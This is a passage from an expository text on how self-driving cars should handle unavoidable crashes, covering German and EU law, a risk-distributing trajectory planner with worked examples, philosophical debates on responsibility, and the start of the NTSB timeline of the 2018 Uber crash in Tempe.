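### Crossing a border

If a country's own residents should choose the rule, a car may need a different rule when it crosses a border. Hölzer asks whether cars would need country-specific versions. This would be technically easy for the voting program, because a car could store a set of average weights for each country and switch between them according to its location.

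Switching rules at a border could change who gets hurt. Suppose one country counts a child's death twice as heavily as an adult's, and its neighbour counts it 1.2 times as heavily. A car must expose either a child to a 10% risk of death or an adult to a 15% risk. In the first country the weighted risks are 20 for the child and 15 for the adult, so the car endangers the adult. In the second they are 12 and 15, so it endangers the child. This could happen on an ordinary trip within Europe, since France fell into a different Moral Machine cluster from many other European countries.

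The car could instead keep the rule of its home country. Its passengers may have had a say in that rule, but pedestrians abroad had none and can't vote to change it. Local rules therefore have a better claim to apply, and drivers already accept that speed limits change at a border. Critics can object that a child's life is worth the same on both sides of the border. Defenders of local rules can reply that reasonable people disagree about how far age should matter, and that each society may settle that question for itself.

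This reply works only for reasonable disagreements. Savulescu and colleagues note that in the Southern cluster, the preference for sparing people of high status was nearly as strong as the preference for sparing the young. A local majority can't make that an acceptable rule for cars, any more than it could justify favouring an ethnic group. Countries could agree on a list of forbidden distinctions and decide the rest locally. The European Union already has some common rules for self-driving cars, under an August 2022 regulation that Kirchmair describes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*.

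National borders also match cultural differences only roughly. A country's average hides disagreement within it, and people in the minority may share the majority view of a neighboring country. Local rules would not help them, and cars with different rules might still meet on the same road. Pedestrians would also have trouble knowing which rule applied. They can see a new speed limit on a road sign, but they couldn't tell that cars had begun to weigh their safety differently unless the government published the rule.

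## Germany's ethics code and the laws that followed

Germany was the first country to write a rule for unavoidable-crash dilemmas into its law. The work began just as Mercedes-Benz got into trouble over the same question. In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, who managed the carmaker's driver-assistance systems and active safety, told the magazine *Car and Driver*, "Save the one in the car." Morris (2016) reported that this meant sacrificing pedestrians if there was no third option.

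Von Hugo argued that if only one death can be prevented with certainty, the car should prevent that one. A car usually has more information about its belted passengers than about the people outside, but guaranteeing one person's safety can greatly increase the risk to others. In the version of the tunnel problem with probabilities, von Hugo's rule would keep the car in its lane, where the passenger is perfectly safe but the child's risk is highest.

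Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, soon disowned the policy. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reproduces Daimler's statement that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that deciding for one person and against another is illegal in Germany. Daimler also claimed that von Hugo had been misquoted, although nobody had yet told *Car and Driver* of an error. The policy disappeared before anyone had to work out its details, but Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, later asked whether it would bind each car or a group of cars deciding jointly.

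When Daimler appealed to German law, no statute dealt with crash software. Its claim had to rest on general criminal and constitutional law, and the body that would apply that law to cars had only just started work.

### The commission's rules

The transport minister's ethics commission first met on 30 September 2016, about a week before the Mercedes interview appeared. Its chairman was Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The other 13 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the German Automobile Club and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. In June 2017 the commission published 20 rules (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017).

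The commission wanted engineers to prevent dilemmas before considering how to resolve them. Under Rule 5, cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. The listed means range from better brakes to confining cars to roads they can handle.

Where a crash is unavoidable, rule 7 puts human life first. A car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission acknowledged that this rule could have bad results in some cases. Hitting a road tanker to spare a pedestrian could cause an oil spill, and hitting the wrong installation could cut off a city's electricity, which might injure more people than it saved. To avoid such results, a car would have to predict the indirect effects of every collision, which no car could do. The commission therefore chose a simple rule that would work in most cases.

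Under Rule 8, nobody can standardise decisions in what the commission called genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. The reasoning comes from criminal law. In 1951 the German lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon from a crowded passenger train on to a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. German law can treat such an act as unlawful and still excuse the person who did it, because of the pressure of the moment. A programmer is under no such pressure, and excusing one person afterwards does not make the act a rule that others should follow.

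The commission also worried about who decides that a car's occupant should die. If children are playing on a hillside road, a human driver can decide to go over the cliff to spare them. In a self-driving car, someone else has made that decision in advance, so even if it is right, the person who dies did not make it. Jason Millar had concluded that passengers should choose how their car is set to respond. The commission did not go that far, but it warned that a state that prescribed the "correct" death would be acting very paternalistically.

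Rule 9 is the most specific and the most disputed. It strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims, or treating the survival of some people as compensation for the death of others. But it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not.

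### Why numbers divided the commission

The ban on offsetting goes back to a court ruling on hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament allowed the air force to shoot down a passenger plane that terrorists were about to use as a weapon. The Constitutional Court struck this power down in February 2006. The first article of Germany's constitution makes human dignity inviolable, and the court held that a state which kills innocent passengers to save people on the ground treats them as mere instruments, even if more people might survive or the passengers would probably die anyway. The commission noted that lawyers and philosophers dispute this judgment, but wrote that lawmakers should respect it.

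It then argued that programming a car is different, because nobody knows at that stage who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may seriously harm a few people, but until anyone knows who they are, vaccination is in their interest too, because it lowers everyone's risk. Similarly, software that minimises the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

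This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In an invented example, a country has one million people, a tenth of whom cycle. Every year ten cars lose their brakes, each heading for a group of five people, and each car could swerve and kill one person instead. The table gives each person's yearly risk of death from these crashes, in millionths.

| What the cars do | Deaths a year | Risk for a cyclist | Risk for anyone else |
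|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Swerve, and the one person could be anybody | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Swerve, and the one person is always a cyclist | 10 | 100 | 0 |

In the second row, the vaccination argument works because everybody's risk falls by the same amount. In the third row, the total is just as low, but the rule has doubled the risk for cyclists. Real traffic is probably between the two, since cyclists are more often alone than people on buses or at crossings.

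Despite this argument, the commission wrote that a self-driving car may not sacrifice one person to save several, that killing or seriously injuring someone is always wrong, and that no one has a duty to die for others. In the next paragraph, it allowed that the answer might be different if several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them to save. In that case, requiring the manoeuvre that would kill the fewest people seemed reasonable to the commission. It admitted that it had not reached a consensus on this point and recommended further study.

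The commission's position is hard to program. The commission approved of minimising deaths as a general policy but condemned deciding to kill a particular person, and it did not explain how software could satisfy both judgments. An engineer who writes code to minimise deaths is setting a general policy, but that same code becomes a decision to kill a particular person when a car carries it out.

Critics of the strict view reply that the hijacked plane is a poor model for traffic. Shooting it down is certain to kill identifiable people, whereas a swerving car changes the risks among road users, who all benefit from a lower total risk. The European Court of Human Rights has been more flexible than the German court. In a case about the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, it accepted that the authorities could use a potentially lethal gas against the hostage-takers, partly because the hostages had a real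 chance of surviving it. Eric Hilgendorf, who led the commission's working group on unavoidable harm, has suggested that the doctrine that one life weighs as much as any number of lives may be defensible only as long as such choices remain hypothetical.

The public heard little of this doubt. According to a transport ministry statement cited by Insurance Journal (2017), software must choose whichever action will hurt people the least. That sounds like a plain instruction to minimise casualties, which is more than the commission had agreed to.

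### From a code to a technical requirement

The commission's rules had no legal force, but parliament wrote some of them into law in July 2021, when it added sections on driverless vehicles to the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e requires every such vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that aims to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider how important each is, with human life as "the highest priority". If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must make "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

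The second property comes from rule 7 and the third from the first part of rule 9. The word "endangering" extends the ban from certain deaths to risks, which are what a planner actually compares. The law omits the ban on offsetting victims and contains no duty to save the larger number. In the bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government argued that no list of individual dilemmas could be complete, so the law should set a general framework for programmers, within the limits of human dignity and the right to life. This is a fair reason not to legislate for specific tunnel or bridge dilemmas, but a weaker one for leaving out a rule about numbers, since "save more people" is as general as "ignore age".

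The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves a vehicle only after the manufacturer makes a binding declaration that the vehicle meets these requirements. The vehicle's keeper must store data on crashes, near misses and unplanned swerves, and hand it over if the authority demands it. The car must also refuse a remote human supervisor's order to make a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone. These rules create accountability for how the software behaves, although the law leaves part of that behaviour to the manufacturer.

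A government decree of June 2022 filled one gap with a rule lawyers call the "Mercedes rule". If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, it must not treat those people's protection as less important than the occupants'. This makes von Hugo's policy illegal in driverless cars on German roads.

### Three cases

In the first case, a car's brakes fail as five people cross in front of it, and it can miss them only by mounting the pavement and killing a man standing there. The commission's rules forbid this, since the man has nothing to do with the danger and saving five people would not justify killing him. The act is less clear. A manufacturer could argue that swerving reduces harm, but courts would interpret the act in light of the constitution, and most German legal scholars believe that human dignity rules out killing one person to save others. The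 2022 decree requires evasive manoeuvres only where they endanger nobody else, so a manufacturer faces less legal risk if its car stays on course.

In another case, the road divides around a traffic island, with five people on one side and one on the other, and the car must go one way or the other. All six are already in danger. The commission could not agree on a similar situation. Under the act, a manufacturer could probably defend a car that steered towards the one person. It could perhaps also defend a car that chose at random, although that car would kill an average of three people per crash instead of one.

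In the second case, the car must endanger either a child or an adult. The commission and the act both rule out considering age, although visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young. Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* presents commission member Christoph Lütge's views on this question under the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". A car that ignores age can still choose by comparing risks. With the risks from the border-crossing example, 10% for the child and 15% for the adult, a car that weights both lives equally endangers the child.

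The third case is a conflict between a passenger and a bystander, as in Nyholm and Smids's example of the lorry and the elderly man on the pavement. The commission reasons that the passengers take part in creating the risks of traffic and the man does not, so the car must stay on the road. The decree requires only that the man's life count for no less than a passenger's. It would therefore allow the car, which carries five people, to mount the pavement.

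The tunnel problem reverses the positions, because the passenger would have to accept danger to spare the child. The commission held that using a car does not by itself give anyone a duty to sacrifice himself. Under the decree, however, the passenger's life cannot count for more than the child's, and if the two lives count equally, the car swerves into the wall. The two positions are compatible if a 5% risk of death is not a "sacrifice", but neither text gives the percentage at which a risk becomes one.

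### Rules elsewhere

The European Commission appointed its own expert group, chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, and proposed judging how it handles risk at all times instead. They argued that a car's behaviour in a dilemma may be ethical if it follows from a continuous distribution of risk that aims at safer roads and at equality between categories of road users. This avoids the German commission's problem of separating genuine dilemmas from ordinary driving, but it needs an agreed measure of a fair distribution, which the recommendation does not supply.

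The group's advice is not binding, but the European Union's August 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles is. The regulation includes both the ban on weighting people by personal characteristics and the rule against putting occupants first. Under it, cars should also take road users' vulnerability into account when they avoid or soften a collision. Like the German act, it does not settle whether a car may steer towards one person to save five.

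Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no specific rule for dilemmas. It requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads become safer overall. This standard applies to results across many journeys, so a manufacturer could meet it with almost any answer to the three cases. The government has said it aims to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027.

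China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines for research and development in driving automation in July 2025. They are advice to developers, so they have less force than a condition a car must meet before it can drive on public roads.

By 2023, no federal or state law in the United States had a rule for such dilemmas. Arizona's law of March 2021 is typical of what states require instead. A driverless car must obey traffic law and, if its driving system fails, reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping safely. The law has no rule for a working car that can't avoid hitting somebody.

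Germany's detailed rules have so far applied to very few cars. According to *Autonomes Fahren*, a May 2026 briefing by the German parliament's research service, the 2021 sections were still in force and allowed driverless vehicles only in areas that the authorities had approved. A bill then before parliament would simplify the law's terms for less automated cars. European approval for driverless vehicles covered only small series of up to 1,500. Many German cities were testing driverless public transport, and some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis that year. Mercedes and BMW had announced that they would drop even their systems that let a driver look away from the road for part of a journey, because these cost too much and few customers wanted them.

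### Unequal treatment without classification

The German code's ban on considering personal features spread more easily than its other parts, but it restricts only what a car may consider. People can still fare unequally under it, partly because sensors do not detect everybody equally well. Suppose a car's software gives no weight to age, and the car needs 15 metres to stop from 60 km/h. If it recognises an adult 16 metres ahead, it stops in time. If it recognises a child only at 12 metres, it hits the child at about 27 km/h.

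Physical differences between people, such as the greater frailty of older people in Goodall's crash statistics, cause a similar problem. If a car is programmed to assume the same risk of death for a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old, it will hit each equally often, and three times as many of the older people will die. If it used the true risks, it would steer towards the 20-year-old whenever it had to hit one of them, which looks very much like a distinction based on a personal feature, age. The German act does not make clear whether estimating how badly someone would be injured counts as "weighting" that person.

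The strict ban applies only when danger to one life or another is unavoidable. In ordinary driving, by contrast, German traffic law requires drivers to take special care around children, older people and people who need help, by slowing down and being ready to brake. Section 1e requires driverless cars to obey the traffic rules for drivers. A car must therefore recognise a child on the pavement in order to slow down, and then disregard the child's age if a crash becomes unavoidable. This is workable for software with a separate emergency mode, but a planner that compares small risks several times a second has no obvious point at which to start ignoring age.

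Bonnefon and colleagues focused on results. They recommended that cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where this is necessary to give them the same protection as other road users. This distinguishes people by how they travel, which is easier to detect than age and less like a judgement of their worth. They also called for software audits to find unwanted effects. An auditor could test how late a car brakes for children, wheelchair users or people with darker skin, and require improvements. The auditor would have to record these features even though the car must not weigh them in a crash.

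## A trajectory planner that distributes risk

Jean-François Bonnefon's expert group left open how to measure a fair distribution of risk. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), proposed a way to measure it and wrote software that uses it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* describes their trajectory planner, which estimates the risk to every nearby road user and applies the same principles in ordinary driving and in emergencies. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version of the paper in February 2023.

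### From paths to risks

Like other trajectory planners, the Munich one starts with many possible paths for the car. A neural network predicts the most likely path of every other road user, with a bell curve around it because a cyclist who will probably ride straight on may still drift to one side. For each of the car's possible paths, the planner calculates the probability *p* of a collision with each road user from the overlap between that user's bell curve and the space the car would occupy.

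It then estimates the harm *H* on a scale from 0 (nobody is hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). The main ingredient is how much the collision would change a road user's speed. If road users 1 and 2 have masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ and speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂, and *α* is the angle between their directions, the change for road user 1 is

Δ*v*₁ = *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos *α*)

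The square root is the relative speed of the two road users, and the fraction makes the change in speed larger for the lighter one. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 48 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. If a 2,500 kg sport utility vehicle (SUV) and a 1,000 kg small car meet head-on at 50 km/h each, the SUV's speed changes by 29 km/h and the small car's by 71 km/h.

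A second formula converts the change in speed into harm:

*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂))

Here *c*₂ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, so that *H* corresponds to the probability of a serious or worse injury. They left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender, and declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

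The risk to a road user on a given path is the highest value that *p* × *H* reaches at any moment, because adding the values from every moment would count the same possible collision many times.

### A ceiling and four costs

Before comparing paths, the planner checks each one against a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this maximum and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however long the delay. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits already cap risk implicitly. The maximum cannot be zero, because a car allowed no risk could never move.

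Among the paths below the ceiling, the car takes the one with the lowest total cost for risk, discomfort and delay. If every path breaks the ceiling, discomfort and delay drop out and only the risk cost counts:

risk cost = *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*D*

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ say how much each principle matters. For *n* road users with risks *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, the four terms are:

- *B* = (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*, the average risk, which is lowest when the total is lowest
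- *E* = the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs
- *M* = (the largest *H*)^*γ*, which represents priority for the worst-off
- *D* = (*r*₁*R*₁ + … + *r*ₙ*R*ₙ) / *n*, a discount for road users who are responsible for the danger

*M* draws on John Rawls and measures only the severity of the worst possible collision, however unlikely. The exponent *γ*, which is at least 1, shrinks this term so that improbable disasters do not dominate every decision.

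In *D*, each *r* runs from 0 to just below 1. Someone who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher *r*. The planner calculates the area that each road user could reach both physically and legally, and a collision outside that area suggests a violation. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small *r*, because their vehicles' mass and speed create most of the danger in traffic. A driver who could run into the car in front also gets one, because only the driver behind can prevent that crash.

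The preprint's formula for *D* omits the division by *n*. As written, the formula could reward a car for raising a rule-breaker's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner must never raise that risk without some benefit, so they presumably intended the division.

### One cyclist, two paths

The earlier choice between squeezing past a cyclist and pulling out towards an oncoming car shows how the formula works. Suppose both paths take the same time and are equally comfortable, nobody is responsible for the danger, and the planner has estimated the following probabilities and harms, which are invented for this example.

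| Road user | Squeeze past | Pull out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 2% × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.8% × 0.5 = 0.004 |
| Passenger | 0 | 0.5% × 0.8 = 0.004 |
| Oncoming driver | 0 | 0.5% × 0.6 = 0.003 |

The passenger would suffer more than the oncoming driver because the oncoming car is heavier. The costs below are calculated with *γ* set at 25 and multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

| Cost | Squeeze past | Pull out |
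|---|---|---|
| *B*, average risk | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| *E*, inequality | 6.67 | 0.67 |
| *M*, worst harm | 0.00 | 3.78 |
| Sum with all weights at 1 | 10.00 | 8.11 |
| Sum with the weight on *M* at 2 | 10.00 | 11.89 |

A car that minimized only total risk would again squeeze past. With equal weights it pulls out, because that spreads the risk much more evenly. If the weight on the worst harm doubles, it squeezes past again, since a head-on crash would be more severe than knocking the cyclist over. A ceiling of 0.008 would rule out squeezing past, regardless of the weights.

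The exponent matters as much as the weights. If *γ* were 20 instead of 25, *M* would rise to 11.53 for pulling out, and a car with equal weights would squeeze past. Responsibility has a limited effect because it discounts only the average risk, while the inequality term still counts the cyclist's risk in full. Even if the cyclist had broken a rule and had an *r* of 0.9, the sums with equal weights would be 7.00 and 6.91, and the car would still pull out.

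### Two thousand simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenes came from recordings of real traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous. They ran the same scenes with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

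Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner put only slightly more risk on the self-driving car than the selfish planner did, and much less on other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than people in vehicles, because a collision injures them more severely.

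In the simulated crashes, total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in the risk model.

A selfish planner is also a weak baseline, because it gives no weight to anyone else's safety. The test included no planner that simply minimised total risk, so its results can't show whether the terms for equality and the worst-off improved anything. The test also left out responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

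### People who create the danger

The planner uses responsibility to reduce one of its terms, but Kauppinen gives it much more importance in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*. In one case, three students race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a lorry. The driver can hit them or steer on to the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to endanger the man, even to save three people, because the students' recklessness forced the choice. In Kauppinen's view, the students do not deserve to die, but they can no longer claim that somebody else should bear the risk they created.

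Kauppinen argues that people lose that claim if they acted voluntarily, could have known that they might create a dangerous situation, and had a reasonable alternative. In a second case, three marathon runners follow misleading signs and jump over a barrier into traffic. They have every reason to believe the road is closed, so their claim is as strong as a bystander's. The driver should therefore steer towards the one person instead of the three.

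Software that checks only for broken rules would probably give the students and the runners the same *r*. Kauppinen considers this inability to judge what people knew or intended a moral drawback of replacing human drivers. One suggested compromise is for humans to take over where collisions with pedestrians are likely, but Kauppinen expects this would cause more accidents overall, and it is impossible in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is hard to judge, but argue that a planner has to use the information available.

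Kauppinen's argument applies even to careful users. Suppose a well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control through no fault of its user and must either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or crash into a ravine. The user chose an activity that everyone knows can endanger others, and the sunbather did not, so the car should put more of the risk on its user, perhaps by steering into the ravine with 80% probability.

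The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin hold that such a user did only what other users do and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame, but somebody still has to bear the risk, and it is fairer if the person whose choice created the risk bears it. This reply is less convincing for passengers who had no good alternative. Under Kauppinen's own conditions, a patient on the way to hospital might owe the sunbather nothing more, and the car would need information about why each passenger was travelling.

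### Sharing the road with human drivers

Krügel and Uhl conducted a representative survey in Germany about risk in ordinary traffic. Participants used an interactive picture of a traffic situation to show how they wanted a self-driving car to drive. Their choices differed significantly from simple collision avoidance, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma found in the surveys on self-sacrificing cars may be weaker when people face risks instead of certain death.

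If the public is willing to share risk, manufacturers have less excuse for putting their customers first. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that they should not do so while self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. In one example, a bus with a human driver and 30 passengers swerves round an animal on a cliff road and into the path of a self-driving car. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly try to swerve back, with a 90% chance of taking the bus over the cliff. If the car steers into the rock face, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying. A car that always protected its occupant would keep going, even though the expected deaths are about 28 if it does and fewer than one if it steers into the rock face.

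Berkey's main concern is what happens when many cars follow such a policy. Self-driving cars will probably be expensive at first, so the policy would move risk from richer people to poorer ones. Owners might answer that they deserve extra protection because their safer cars reduce the danger for everyone. Berkey would accept this argument if everybody could afford such a car, but not while access depends on wealth. Robotaxis weaken the link with wealth because a passenger needs only the fare, but Berkey expected that using them for every journey would, for a time, still cost more than owning an ordinary car.

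A manufacturer could object that nobody condemns the sale of large SUVs, which also protect their occupants by putting other people at greater risk. Berkey answers that perhaps we should condemn it, and that we overlook the harm because making most products safer for their buyers endangers no one else.

The planner's equality term, *E*, compares the risks to people in a single scene, whereas Berkey compares the risks that people face over all their journeys. Since few people know which position they will be in when a crash happens, Berkey expects minimising total harm to usually spread those risks evenly. On that view, a large weight on equality within each scene could increase total harm while making the outcome only slightly fairer. Berkey makes an exception for pedestrians and cyclists, who endanger others much less and may deserve more protection than an equal share of risk would give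 them. The planner's formula can't show how one set of weights affects different groups across a whole fleet.

### Letting traffic law decide

Engineers at Ford and Stanford University reject weighing one person's risk against another's. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the work began with the question of whether Ford's policy of always following the law applied to self-driving cars. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) argue that American law already sets out what a car should do in a dilemma, with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate".

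The law they mean includes court decisions as well as traffic rules. A Texas court held that drivers commit no offence if they prudently leave their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed into it. More generally, a driver who breaks a rule may plead necessity if breaking it was the only reasonable way to avoid a greater, imminent harm. Drivers also owe every other road user a duty of care.

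D'Amato and colleagues turn this into an order of priority. The car must keep its duty of care to every road user, even when breaching it towards one would resolve a conflict with another. Within that limit, it may break a traffic rule only if there is no other way to avoid an imminent collision. To program the duty of care, engineers draw a zone around the car that varies with speed, road surface and the type of road user nearby. The car breaches its duty if it plans a path that brings somebody into this zone, unless that person is already part of the danger.

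Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the Ford and Stanford car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line and returns. If there is an oncoming car, it stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian, regardless of who would be hurt more. If staying in the lane gave the pedestrian a 30% risk of serious injury, and crossing the line gave each of two people in the oncoming car a 1% risk, a planner that minimised total risk would cross, but the Ford and Stanford car would still stay in its lane.

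Its designers accept that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome, but the car does not need to predict injuries or rank people. It also does not draw anyone new into a crash, which resembles the German commission's protection of people who had no part in creating a danger. The designers still make a moral judgement when they choose the size of the zone. D'Amato and colleagues note that too large a zone could rule out useful evasive manoeuvres. In the example, a slightly smaller one might let the car pass between the pedestrian and the oncoming car.

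### Everyday conflicts and human reasons

Most conflicts on the road are much less dramatic. For example, a car may be stuck behind a slow cyclist where a solid line forbids overtaking. D'Amato and colleagues think the car should generally wait, and its developer should ask regulators to change the rule if it does nothing for safety. Researchers at Delft University of Technology consider this too rigid. They start from the principle of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people it affects.

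For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts and sorted their answers into 13 categories of reasons. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about traffic rules when following them strictly would defeat other important aims.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, describes a supervisor that monitors a planner. The supervisor scores from 0 to 1 how well the car's behaviour serves a policymaker, a cyclist and the person in the car. The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds. The occupant's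 score begins to fall after the car has been within 12 metres of the cyclist for 10 seconds. If any score drops below 0.7, the planner must look for a new path.

In a simulation without the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, it began replanning after 11.5 seconds, briefly crossed the line to overtake, and arrived after 18 seconds. But the supervisor only signals that something is wrong. The car overtook because the planner could penalize the forbidden lane less after that signal, and Suryana and colleagues leave open how the planner should choose when reasons conflict.

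*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a second system, which scores four paths: staying behind the cyclist, or overtaking with a small, medium or large gap. Each path's score is a weighted average of the three people's scores. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, which is worrying for cyclists. One likely cause is that the system averages each score over time, so a brief close pass lowers the cyclist's score much less than a car following close behind for a long time.

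Small changes in the weights sometimes switched the chosen path abruptly. To discourage lopsided weights, the system multiplies every score by a number that shrinks as the weights become less equal and is zero if any person's weight is zero. But this number is the same for all four paths, so it cannot change which path is chosen. The Delft systems make a conflict easier to see, but someone still has to decide how much each person's reasons count.

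### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend particular weights or a particular ceiling. They want all road users to agree on these settings, and expect the choices to differ between countries and perhaps individuals. They planned to ask people which settings they preferred. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Suryana and colleagues, the reply criticised a lack of transparency about how the designers select principles, resolve conflicts between them, and align the decisions with law and public expectations.

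Publishing the formula makes the planner more transparent than a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers. But few citizens could say whether *γ* should be 20 or 25, even though that difference changed the car's choice in the cyclist example. A public body could instead ask people how a car should behave, such as how much room it should leave a cyclist, and have engineers find weights that produce that behaviour. However, different weights may fit the same answers but produce different behaviour in a situation nobody asked about.

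### How well a car can predict injuries

Any comparison of risks also depends on the estimates of harm. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) describes a system that chooses between hitting pedestrians and hitting a rigid barrier. In one simulation, the car is travelling at 72 km/h when it detects the danger 10 metres ahead, and braking slows it only to 62 km/h before impact. The system estimates pedestrians' injuries from impact speed alone, although the pedestrian's age and the type of vehicle also matter. One of the British studies used for these estimates covered just 108 collisions. The system estimates occupants' injuries from how far the front of the car would crumple, which the designers calculate by treating the car as a weight on a spring.

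Geisslinger and colleagues use more variables, but their collision probabilities include only the uncertainty about where other people will move, not errors in detecting people or controlling the car. Small errors in estimating harm can also change the planner's choice. In the cyclist example, if the planner put the passenger's harm at 0.85 instead of 0.80, the cost of pulling out would rise from 8.11 to 21.8 and the car would squeeze past. The high exponent causes this sensitivity. A low one would reduce it, but the worst-harm term would then far outweigh the others unless its weight were tiny.

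### From simulation to the road

The software had been validated only in simulations when TUM (2023) announced in February 2023 that it would test it in traffic on its research vehicle, EDGAR. The code is open source, so any company could adopt it, but no robotaxi operator appears to have said publicly that its cars use this planner or a similar one.

Planners that learn from examples have no obvious place for a formula with four terms, but engineers could still use it in training and testing, as Keeling proposed doing with moral principles. For instance, they could penalise a neural network in training whenever it chose a path with a high risk cost. Suryana and colleagues suggest that their system could let regulators score a car's planned paths before approving the car, without seeing the manufacturer's code.

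## What crashes of real self-driving cars show

Robotaxi companies reveal little about how their planners weigh one person's risk against another's, so crashes are the main public evidence of what the cars do when somebody is in danger. None of the collisions below was clearly an unavoidable-crash dilemma, in which the car's only choice is whom to harm. In the two worst collisions, the software incorrectly identified what was in front of the car or underneath it, and then rules its designers wrote for ordinary purposes made the harm worse.

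### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The software was driving, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline to a tenth of a second. The distances below are estimates based on the recorded speeds.

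| Seconds before impact | Distance | Speed | Software's label for Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 108 m | 71 km/h | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 100 m | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still |
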